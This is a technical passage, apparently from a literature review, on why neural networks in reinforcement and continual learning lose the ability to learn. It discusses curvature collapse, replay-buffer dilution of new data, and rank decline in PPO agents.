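Lyle and colleagues tested whether training itself makes the curvature worse. They started two networks from the same random weights, then trained one by Q-learning and moved the other's weights in random steps of the same length. They then measured the loss curvature for the task of changing each network's predictions by random amounts. The steepest directions became steeper in both networks, but much more so in the trained one. Updates in the trained network also began to conflict, so reducing the error on one input increased the error on another. Moving away from the initial weights therefore did not fully explain the change.

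The link to performance in real agents is less certain. On Atari, Lyle and colleagues saw no obvious relation between an agent's Hessian eigenvalues and its score, although they computed the eigenvalues for only one run per game. The similarity between gradients for different transitions was more informative. In the game Freeway, some DQN agents learn well and others never start learning. The gradients stayed closely aligned in every run that failed and became more distinct in every run that succeeded. The researchers could not tell whether the alignment was a cause or a symptom of the failure.

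*Directions of Curvature as an Explanation for Loss of Plasticity* (Lewandowski, Tanaka and colleagues, 2023) found that, in image-classification tasks with changing data, networks stopped learning well at about the same time as they lost directions with meaningful curvature. Methods that preserved the ability to learn also preserved these directions.

*Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Prakash, He and colleagues, 2025) develops this into a more precise account. In one experiment, a network learned a long series of image-classification tasks. At the start of task 50, its Hessian had a broad spread of positive eigenvalues, but by task 300 nearly all of them were close to zero.

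Their theory covers a simplified network in which only the first layer learns and each rectifier's on-off pattern stays fixed. The error along each direction then shrinks at a rate set by the corresponding eigenvalue of a matrix of gradient dot products. The network can learn a task within a limited number of steps only if most of its initial error lies in directions with large enough eigenvalues. Counting those directions resembles measuring feature rank but improves on it, because the number of training steps and the learning rate determine the cutoff, and the task determines which directions matter.

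Prakash and colleagues regard dormant units, low feature rank and large weights as aspects of this collapse. They also propose combining two training penalties to keep effective feature rank high and weights small. This method matched or outperformed existing methods on supervised and reinforcement learning tasks. Because it also keeps weights small, its success does not show that raising the rank alone would be enough.

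This unified account may be compatible with the several causes that Lyle and colleagues describe. A large target offset, dead units and label changes can damage a network in different ways yet leave it with similar gradients. Curvature would then describe the state in which learning is slow, but it would not explain what put a particular value network in that state.

### New data in a growing buffer

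*The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026) offers a theory in which a network learns slowly because new data have too little influence. It analyses fitted Q-iteration with a replay buffer that keeps everything. After k episodes, the newest transition for a given time step makes up only 1/k of the stored data for that step. If the network has already minimised its loss on the older data, the gradient at the start of the next round is

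(1/k) × gradient from the newest transition + effect of the changed targets

The newest transition has a weight of 1/100 after 100 episodes and 1/10,000 after 10,000. The paper argues that the resulting small gradients can leave a network stuck for a long time where the loss is nearly flat.

The effect of the changed targets does not shrink in proportion to 1/k, so the total gradient need not either. That decay is guaranteed only at the last step of an episode, where the target contains no estimate of later value. Real replay buffers also discard old data, so in a buffer that holds the latest million transitions, the weight of a new transition stops falling once the buffer is full.

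This mechanism also differs from capacity loss. The target-fitting test changes the targets for all the sampled states at once, so a network that had only received small gradients from new data could still do well on it. Sampling recent transitions more often, the paper's remedy, improved TD3, double DQN and SAC. These gains show that old data can slow an agent's learning, but not that its network has lost the ability to learn.

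The paper also attributes the problem to a loss of rank in the matrix of gradient dot products, though its theory here is less complete. This matrix almost certainly has full rank for a sufficiently large network with random weights. The paper points out that this guarantee no longer holds when a network starts each round from trained weights, but it does not prove that the rank falls.

### The same decline in PPO

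Rank and capacity also decline in PPO, and Moalla and colleagues found that both declines worsen when the agent makes more passes over each batch of data. PPO discards its data after each round of training, so the decline does not require a replay buffer or old data. Its policy network does not fit bootstrapped values or take a maximum over actions, and it could collapse even when the value network was performing well. Large value targets and diverging Q-values therefore cannot be the direct cause in the policy network, although errors in the value network can still affect its training. PPO and off-policy agents both repeatedly train one set of weights while the data and the objective change. These changes are a plausible common cause, with bootstrapping from unseen actions as an additional cause in off-policy value networks.
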